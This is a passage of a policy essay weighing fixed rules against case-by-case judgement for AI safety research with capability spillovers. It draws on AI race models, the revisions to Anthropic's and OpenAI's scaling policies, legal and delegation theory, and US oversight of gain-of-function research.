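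The minimal-spillover rule doesn't meet these requirements very well. Its results depend on which metric a researcher chooses, as with calibration and the Brier score, and a rival would not know about most projects until publication. The large computing clusters used to train frontier models are much easier to monitor. So the case for simple, checkable rules is a stronger argument for limits on training and deployment than for a ban on safety projects with side effects.

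### Restraint by one side

A rule that only one company follows may give the lead to a less careful one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each bears only a third of the risk its speed adds for the group but keeps the full benefit of arriving early. When all three race, they spend half their computing power on capabilities research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the model's comparisons are more informative than its absolute numbers.

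If a common rule held all three laboratories to the share that is best for them jointly, the chance would fall to 6 per cent. If one laboratory adopted that share alone, its rivals would reduce their shares from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance would fall to 57 per cent. This is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. It is still worthwhile, but the laboratory would have to accept a poor chance of winning the prize.

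In Gan's model, more productive safety research also leads laboratories to race faster, an effect that a test for capabilities would miss. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. About a quarter of the benefit is lost even though the safety research has taught nobody how to build a stronger model, so no rule about the content of research could prevent the loss.

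Publication also affects the incentive to race. In Gan's ideal case, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace that is best for them collectively. In practice, laboratories publish late, keep some results private, and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. Even so, a finding that everyone receives at once rewards racing less than one that a single company keeps.

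Whether the careful side should give up its lead depends on the size of the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can illustrate this with two teams whose skill levels are public. If the leader insists on full care, a rival who is Δ behind can win by taking slightly less care than 1 − Δ, so the chance of disaster is about Δ. If the leader instead cuts corners to stay ahead, the chance is 1 − Δ/e. Giving up the race is therefore safer for the world when Δ is less than e/(1 + e).

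When e is 1, for example, a leader who is 0.2 ahead creates an 80 per cent chance of disaster by defending its position, and a 20 per cent chance by letting the rival win. With a lead of 0.6, defending it is safer, because the chance of disaster is 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the rival wins. A leader with a small lead has to be reckless to keep it, and stepping aside allows the rival to be more careful. But this assumes that the rival takes as much care as it can while still winning. If the rival would be reckless anyway, giving up even a small lead could be a mistake.

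### The case for racing

Some governments and companies conclude that they should try to win the race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument for racing before rejecting it. AGI here means AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of mental work. The argument's premises are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who develops it, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

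Defenders of racing add that AGI could bring enormous benefits, and that it is better to have them sooner. They also expect alignment research to need stronger models, to study and to use as researchers. If so, slowing down would delay safety as well as capabilities. And if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a small lead could become a very large one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that safety work loses much of its value in a race. A test that shows a model is dangerous is useful only if the developer can stop. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from models at each level of capability. Even perfect alignment would not prevent a government from misusing AGI, or a frightened rival from starting a war to stop it. A race also leaves too little time to negotiate agreements and pass laws.

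They also doubt that a narrow win would bring domination. A country might need to be many levels ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got there. Their tables give the payoff to one country, and change as the argument proceeds:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
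| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing already stops being the dominant strategy in the third row. But racing never does worse than holding back in that row, and it does better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on the added benefits of cooperation in the bottom row, which they support by arguing that agreements, verification and perhaps deterrence are feasible.

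Even in the last row, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the ranking alone doesn't determine what to do in a stag hunt. If losing to an authoritarian rival were worth −5 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to three quarters. If a race were worse than losing, perhaps because it was likely to cause extinction, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. They mention this last possibility but set it aside.

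Much therefore depends on whether one side's decision to race would affect its rival's. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI between governments, citing fairly low state investment in frontier systems, the movement of researchers between countries, and the open release of many models. They feared that if one country began to race, others would follow. Their argument against racing is much weaker if the rival is certain to race regardless, and they take no position on whether to race in that case.

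Whether a country can trust a rival that is willing to slow down depends on how well it can observe the rival's research, and the harm from misjudging the rival depends on the size of the country's lead. A country that is two years ahead can slow down for several months and resume if the rival doesn't respond. With a lead of only two months, the country would risk its position by doing this, although it would also have less of an advantage to protect.

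These considerations matter much more for training runs and national programmes than for ordinary safety research. A rival government would probably not notice that a safety team had turned down an interpretability project, let alone slow its own work in return. Going ahead with the project would also do little to keep a country in front if the results are public and the spillover is as small as Christiano thinks.

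## How developers' fixed commitments have fared

Companies that train frontier models have tried fixed rules. Anthropic promised in 2023 to hold back models that crossed certain thresholds until it had particular safeguards ready, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. How companies have treated these promises is some of the best evidence on whether rules about AI development hold under commercial pressure.

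This evidence applies only partly to the dispute about safety research. Companies that build frontier models made these promises, and the thresholds concern dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, rather than spillovers. A company might have to give up a major product to keep its promise. A researcher who turns down a project under the minimal-spillover rule usually gives up much less, so she may find her rule easier to keep. But a company has a board, compliance staff and outside critics who read its policy closely, while a researcher may have nobody checking on her.

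### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on a framework that Christiano was developing with ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Eight months earlier, Christiano had argued against a fixed rule for safety researchers, but he helped to shape one for companies. The two positions are compatible, since he had always favoured restraint more when the advance in capabilities was deliberate.

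The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model. Before releasing the model, the company would have experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it, and would release it only if they failed. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

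Anthropic planned to test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that reached the warning level just after passing a test would have at most four times that much effective compute by the next one, still below the dangerous level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training.

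Anthropic also anticipated the argument that a pause is pointless if rivals carry on. It measured the risk from its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, and explained in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments before using that exception. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

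### What happened to the promise before 2026

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found some minor lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses had created little risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set one. Both changes are easy to defend, since a rushed test may be worse than a late one, but they resolved two of the lapses by loosening the rules.

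In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but the policy by then required it to act as if they had unless it could show otherwise. The company says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The fixed rule changed what the company did, and Anthropic considers the burden reasonable.

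In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by a few such people would add little to the dangers expected at that level. This may be right, but when a company relaxes a requirement in the month it first applies, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because the requirement was unnecessary or inconvenient.

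By then, Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic had therefore abandoned the reasoning of the 2023 footnote at least nine months before it rewrote the policy.

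### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the precautions Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The duty to delay now applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic at first defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The table compares Anthropic's promises, at three dates, about what it would do if it lacked the required safeguards.

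| Anthropic's position | 2023 | May 2025 | 2026, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Pause | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, unless it lowers its requirements | No required delay |

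Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes between "burning a lead", which means using an advantage over rivals to slow down, and dropping out of the race. Anthropic has promised to burn a lead but no longer promises to drop out. Carlsmith points out that a company can burn a lead only for as long as the lead lasts, which may not be long if everyone is racing. Anthropic's promise also applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. The duty to delay is therefore weakest when a careless rival is close behind, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

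Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. Governments had also become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

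Anthropic's underlying argument was that if a careful developer pauses and its competitors don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The difficulty of the safeguards is the least convincing of these reasons, because the rule was written for that situation. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that meeting the higher levels might require scientific breakthroughs, and it promised to pause if it couldn't meet them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had also foreseen competition, which is why it wrote the footnote about other companies' models.

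The vagueness of the thresholds is a better reason, because a rule that nobody can apply doesn't restrain anyone. But Anthropic had already handled doubtful cases in 2025 by treating its models as dangerous because it could not show that they weren't. It could have kept that approach for higher levels, though it might have had to pause for a long time on weak evidence. Anthropic also worried that its uncertainty would make it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

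Anthropic's expectations of outside help seem to have changed most. It had hoped that by the time models became this capable, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate the response. Railton's view implies that a consequentialist should revise a policy when one of its main assumptions fails. But the 2023 promise was not conditional on that assumption, so employees, customers and rivals who took it at face value had little reason to expect it to lapse if governments did nothing.

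Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It chose not to, because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. Retreating openly from a promise is better for outsiders than keeping it in name only, because they can see that they need some other protection. But an open retreat may also do harm that a quiet one would not. Carlsmith argues that assuming rivals will race can help cause a race. A public refusal to stop alone may encourage that assumption, even if it comes with an offer to stop together.

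The new policy weakens Anthropic's duty to stop but requires it to disclose more. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the policy, must both approve. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

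Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its board approves each change after consulting the Trust. A promise that a company can rewrite this way protects outsiders mainly because retreating from it is public and embarrassing. This still has some value, since a company that relies on its judgement can change its mind without telling anyone.

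### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks associated with a model that reaches High before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development. A committee of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

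In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

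These conditions make the clause stricter than a right to match the least careful company, but some of them protect more than others. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI required an 8. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 2, OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival after dropping to 3. Whether the clause allows that drop depends almost entirely on the condition about overall risk.

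That condition is hard to apply when several companies reason the same way. If the rival's model creates a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and four other developers each add half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards, each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the chance to 7 per cent. Dismissing each contribution as small is the same mistake as rounding a project's small spillover down to zero. The condition would work better if each company had to estimate the risk assuming that the others would relax their safeguards too.

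The requirement to announce an adjustment is more useful. If OpenAI follows its procedure, outsiders will learn that competition has weakened its safeguards, and they can ask what evidence it had about the rival. They may find it harder to tell whether OpenAI has met the ordinary requirements. In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't fully specify the level of assurance. The critic added that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

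OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the EU's AI Act, that it will keep using and revising its Preparedness Framework to define its own approach. Parts of that approach go further than the law requires, and OpenAI remains free to change them itself.

A commitment can also weaken even if nobody breaks or rewrites it. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Because that amount is fixed, it matters less as the company grows. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the whole pledge would equal only 1.25 per cent of what the company had after four years. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because it is hard to tell safety research from capabilities research.

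### Restraint in 2026

Companies have also held back since Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise. In 2026, after safety problems with their own systems, OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments. These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept delay in a competitive market, but they support fixed rules only if the rules caused the delay.

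OpenAI's framework could have required both of the company's decisions, because its High threshold can block a release and its Critical threshold can block further development. But OpenAI's leaders have to judge when they have reduced the risks "sufficiently", so a pause under the framework still involves considerable discretion. The case for crediting the written rule would be strong if OpenAI had recorded the threshold crossing before deciding to stop, and had named the safeguards that would allow it to resume. If executives stopped because an incident alarmed them and consulted the framework afterwards, the credit belongs to their judgement.

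Anthropic's pause looks more like a discretionary decision. Its 2026 policy requires delay only for highly capable models, and only when the company has a clear lead or its close rivals all have strong safeguards. The policy left the choice to Anthropic unless it had concluded that its models counted as highly capable. An April 2026 clarification had already stressed that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments didn't cover.

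If discretion was responsible, these pauses count somewhat in favour of case-by-case judgement, since people with a lot to lose commercially still decided to stop. But they were responding to problems they could see, and a capabilities spillover from an interpretability project causes no visible incident. A company's willingness to stop after a scare is therefore weak evidence that a researcher will turn down a project whose harm she can only estimate. It is also weak evidence about thresholds, which companies adopted in order to act before anything went wrong.

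In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued, as Gan notes, for using the time gained by slower development for safety research. His appeal fits the reasoning behind Anthropic's rewrite, that developers need to exercise restraint together. It also makes that reasoning easier to test, because other companies and governments can respond to the appeal.

### Why companies drop rules

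Anthropic may have rewritten its promise because of competition, because the promise was badly drafted, or because the company had learned more and was right to revise it. These explanations can all be partly true, and the rewrite alone is poor evidence for choosing between them, since we would expect it under any of them.

The timing of the rewrite is suggestive but doesn't establish why Anthropic made it. One of the company's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but added that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The old policy was therefore likely to become more demanding soon, which would give a company under competitive pressure a motive to change it. The same facts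 also show that staff were having trouble applying the threshold, which is another possible reason for the rewrite.

Internal forecasts from early 2026 would help show why Anthropic changed its rule. If the company expected the old rule to force a long pause within months, and discussed how much ground it would lose to rivals, competition becomes the more likely explanation. If it expected no pause for years, the rule's immediate effects can hardly have been the reason. Motivated reasoning could have played a part in either case, so even a sincere account from the company would not be enough.

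Outsiders could test whether the old thresholds were too vague by giving several independent teams the thresholds and the same evidence about a model, then asking each team whether the model had crossed them. Wide disagreement would confirm the vagueness. If the teams mostly agreed, the wording would seem a less likely cause of Anthropic's uncertainty.

There is some evidence that drafting was a real problem. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and said that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the July version, a model crosses the threshold if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided that it wouldn't count if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed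 it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company was still struggling with the definition after it had removed most of the duty to pause, when it had less to gain from keeping the threshold vague.

Whether the revision was sensible depends partly on what people with no stake in the company would have advised on the same evidence. It also depends on what Anthropic does if its circumstances change. The company says it can't follow the stricter standards alone. That obstacle would be gone if its main rivals accepted a binding and verifiable duty to pause, or if a government imposed one on all of them. If Anthropic supported such a duty, including the parts that would delay its own products, that would suggest it meant what it said about acting alone. New objections would suggest that its real concern was what it would lose by pausing.

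Anthropic's account of the record so far also lacks the most informative kind of case, one in which a model had clearly crossed a threshold, the safeguards were feasible but slow to build, and waiting for them would have meant falling well behind a rival. Anthropic kept its rule in 2025, when the safeguards were achievable without an unreasonable burden, and withdrew it before reaching levels at which it thought the safeguards might be impossible.

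## Procedures between a fixed rule and free judgement

A developer can choose an arrangement between keeping a strict rule and giving it up, though Anthropic's experience can make those look like the only two options. Lawyers and economists have studied such arrangements for decades, and the American government has tried several of them for research with dangerous germs.

### Rules and standards in law

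Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, in the case before it. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and the court then has to decide it.

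Whether a rule or a standard takes less time overall depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a research field needs 200 hours to write a rule about spillovers and one hour to apply it to each project, but 20 hours to write a vague standard and ten hours to apply it. The totals are equal at 20 projects, and beyond that the rule takes less time. The rule saves time only if the projects resemble one another, since otherwise its writers spend much of their time on situations that never arise.

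Rules and standards also go wrong in different ways. A 50 mph speed limit stops a careful driver from going faster on an empty road (lawyers call this overinclusive) and permits 50 mph in thick fog (underinclusive). A standard can fit both cases, but the court may misjudge them, and drivers may wrongly predict how it will rule. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow treats precision and timing as separate choices. A lawmaker can write a detailed rule with a lower limit for fog, and a court can apply a standard crudely. The minimal-spillover rule could likewise be more precise. It could allow spillovers up to a stated size in work on detecting deceptive models, though that size would be hard to choose without records of past spillovers.

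The legal comparison is imperfect because a court applying a standard to a crash knows that the crash happened, while safety researchers rarely learn what effects their spillovers had. Researchers applying a standard therefore usually have to rely on their own forecast of those effects.

### Limiting a biased decision-maker

Economists have studied how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström, who helped found this theory of delegation around 1980, treated delegation as choosing a set of permitted actions, from which the better-informed person picks freely.

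Suppose a funder supports a safety programme whose director decides how many days of AI acceleration to accept as a side effect of the programme's work. The right number depends on facts that only she knows and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. She always wants two days more than the right number. The funder's loss is the square of the gap between her choice and the right number.

| What the funder permits | Average loss |
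|---|---|
| Any number of days | 4.0 |
| Up to 8 days | 2.9 |
| Exactly 5 days | 8.3 |
| None | 33.3 |

The cap of 8 days does best. It stops her only when the right number is above 6, and in those cases the right number averages 8. Below the cap she still spends two days too many, but the funder accepts this in order to use what she knows. In general, if she wants b days too many, the best cap is 10 − b. Once b reaches 5, the funder should ignore her and fix the number at 5. The ban does very badly here because I assumed that the right number averages 5. If it were nearly always close to zero, a ban would do little harm, as in the earlier model of judgement and a ban.

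*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the same problem within one person. Somebody planning her savings wants to keep her options open because she expects to learn more about her needs, but she also expects to feel tempted to overspend. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. If, roughly, stronger needs don't become rare too abruptly, this minimum is the only rule she needs, and she can choose freely above it. A minimum for savings is a maximum for spending, so the result resembles the cap in the table. The paper suggests that its analysis also applies where one person's choice has side effects on others.

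The best arrangement may need more than a simple limit. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two results in the original paper and showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a burden attached to some choices that benefits nobody. A 40-page application form might work this way, because a team would fill it in only for a project it valued highly, though it may value the project for its prestige.

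A limit of this kind works well in research only if researchers know something useful that the person setting it doesn't, and they plainly do. They also have to be biased towards accepting too much, which is probably more common inside AI companies than at small non-profits. Two other conditions are harder to meet in research. First, someone has to be able to check whether the limit is kept. A bank can see how much a customer saves, but nobody can see a spillover directly, so the director could exceed her cap without anyone noticing. Second, the limit has to hold when it becomes painful, which is doubtful if the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Caps on things people can count, such as computing power or the number of engineers who may read an unpublished result, come closer to meeting the theory's assumptions.

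### Oversight of dangerous pathogen research

In the United States, gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits, has gone through a pause, case-by-case review and a ban within twelve years. In two studies published in 2012, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which are often used as a stand-in for people in research on respiratory disease. The researchers identified mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory or that somebody could misuse the published findings.

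In the autumn of 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing such work case by case. Agencies had to refer a proposal to HHS if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced in ways that could cause a pandemic. A review group then weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation.

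HHS lists only four projects that the group has reviewed. Two were flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and then fallen under the pause. NIH, the department's main research agency, referred them to the group in 2018. The group asked for changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and the projects received funding in 2019. Their researchers had waited more than four years, about one year for the review and the rest for the government to decide how to conduct it. The group found the dangerous parts of the other two projects, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. One project went ahead without those parts, and the other received no funding.

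The review group refused half of the research it saw, so it did not approve projects automatically, but the process for deciding which research it saw was weak. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) identified gaps that might let risky research escape review. Becker's Hospital Review, in *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, quoted GAO's complaint that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". GAO wanted a clear standard for "reasonably anticipated", but HHS had not supplied one by December 2025.

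NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on a list of especially dangerous agents, far more than the four referrals, but most of that work may not have enhanced any agent. Researchers could also change proposals that seemed to need the extra review, or remove the risky part, so the prospect of review may have stopped some experiments that were never counted as referrals.

Critics wanted quite different changes. The government's biosecurity advisers, in NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings and Recommendations* (2022), called the department's review "generally appropriate as designed" but criticised its wording on risks and benefits. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, stressed the advisers' finding that privately funded work went largely unseen. One public comment sent to NSABB (2023) asked for "legally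 binding, exceptionless regulation", meaning that there would be no exceptions to the duty to undergo review. The proposal would still have allowed studies that independent screening judged valuable enough to justify their risks.

The government issued a broader policy in May 2024. It was due to start a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement and a suspension of funding in the meantime. The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

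The United States Government (2026) published the replacement policy in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only might have such an outcome goes to a single independent board, which should answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

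Officials presented this as a move towards rules. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the HHS agency responsible for emergency preparedness, promises one clear standard in place of "multiple, complex and subjective policies". But much of the ban is a standard in Kaplow's sense. It applies to any pathogen, whereas older policies relied more on lists. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), calls the distinction between a "substantial risk" and a mere potential critical, and experts have to judge what is likely to draw it. The definition also has a footnote instruction to weigh the benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. Deciding what the ban covers therefore involves the weighing that a ban should avoid,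 much as weighing came back when Hendrycks and Mazeika left boxes empty on their X-Risk Sheets.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told a magazine in a report republished by 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). But Wain-Hobson (2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*) welcomed both the ban and the board, because he thinks no list can cover everything biologists might try.

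The suspended projects can move forward only once the agencies have published guidance and set up the board, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The guidance is due by mid-November 2026, so those projects will have waited about 17 months even if there are no delays.

GAO interviewed eight experts, who split four to four on whether this research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Seven agreed that it can be dangerous, though seven also knew of no outbreak that had definitely come from it. Experts still disagree about the benefits after more than a decade, so a panel comparing the benefits and spillovers of AI safety projects should expect similar disagreement.

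### One project under seven procedures

A team might have an idea for an interpretability method that locates the parts of a language model involved in deception. It might also reveal parts that contribute little during training. Engineers could leave those out and train a model for a fifth less money, or get 25 per cent more training for the same money. If developers' effective computing power quadruples every year, an extra 25 per cent equals ln(1.25)/ln(4) of a year's growth, or about 60 days. This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes the whole field adopts the saving and nobody else would have found it soon.

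Let one unit of value be the value of delaying powerful AI by a day. The method's safety benefit is 10 units, and the team's next-best project, which has no spillover, is worth 3. The team puts the chance that engineers will use the method at 10 per cent, for an expected harm of 6. Suppose engineers with no stake in the project correctly put the chance at 20 per cent, for an expected harm of 12.

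Under the fixed rule, the decision depends on what the team counts as a gain in capabilities. If the team only compares a model's test scores before and after applying the method, it will find no gain and go ahead. The interpretability work that H3 benefited from would have passed in the same way. If the team counts a foreseeable gain in training efficiency, it must refuse the project and do the one worth 3.

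Under free judgement, the team calculates an expected gain of 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 and goes ahead. In fact, the project is worth 10 − 12 − 3 = −5.

A raised bar would have prevented this mistake. Somebody outside the team sets a margin in advance, ideally from records of how far teams have overrated their own projects. Here the team's estimate is 6 too high, so suppose the margin is 6. The project fails, while one that the same team rated at 8 would pass and really be worth 2. The procedure takes little work, because nobody has to review each case. But the team knows where the bar is, and can clear it by convincing themselves that the chance of engineers using the method is below 2 per cent, which isn't hard when all the numbers are guesses.

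Under a default ban with exceptions granted by an independent panel, the team cannot begin until the panel agrees. The panel would refuse the project as it stands, but it could also ask for changes, as the HHS group did with the flu projects. Suppose the team agrees to develop the method only on finished models, without studying training, and this cuts the chance of a spillover to 5 per cent. The expected harm then drops to 3, and the project is worth 4 more than its alternative. This procedure gives the team more reason to redesign the project than any other here.

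The difficulty is that review takes time. If the method loses its value steadily over 18 months, a 90-day review loses a sixth of the benefit and reduces the advantage from 4 to about 2.3. A wait as long as the flu researchers had would leave no benefit. The panel also reviews only the projects referred to it, so a team that honestly considers its spillover negligible may never apply. Random audits of projects whose teams claim no spillover would help. The government could impose such audits on biologists because it pays for their work, but an AI company pays for its own safety research and would have to accept the panel's authority voluntarily.

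A spillover budget sets one limit for the whole programme, say 30 days of expected acceleration a year, which its director divides among projects. She should rank projects by how much they gain over their alternatives per day of acceleration. For the interpretability method, this is 7/6, or about 1.2, on the team's estimate and 7/12, or about 0.6, on the outsiders'. If the other applicants offer 2 units per day and can use the whole budget, the method gets no days on either estimate.

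Hendrycks's ratio is a good way to allocate a fixed allowance here, although Christiano was right that a ratio is a bad measure of a project's value. The ratio of the last project to fit within the allowance serves as Christiano's X. Projects without spillovers use none of the allowance, so their infinite ratios cause no problems. Each day of acceleration does one unit of harm, so a project with a ratio below 1 does more harm than good, and the director shouldn't approve it just because she has days left over.

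A budget is fairly resistant to wishful thinking about benefits. If every team exaggerates its gains by the same factor, neither the ranking nor the total spillover changes. Underestimating spillovers is more serious. If every team halves its estimate, the programme causes 60 days of acceleration while reporting 30, and without a good way to measure spillovers nobody may find out. Government budgets have related problems. Halac and Yared study fiscal rules for governments that are inclined to overspend and whose needs persist from year to year. They note that a constitution can't cover every contingency, so some discretion may be best. Research needs probably persist too, so a team that asks for an exceptional allowance this year is likely to ask again next year, and the director should consider that before she agrees.

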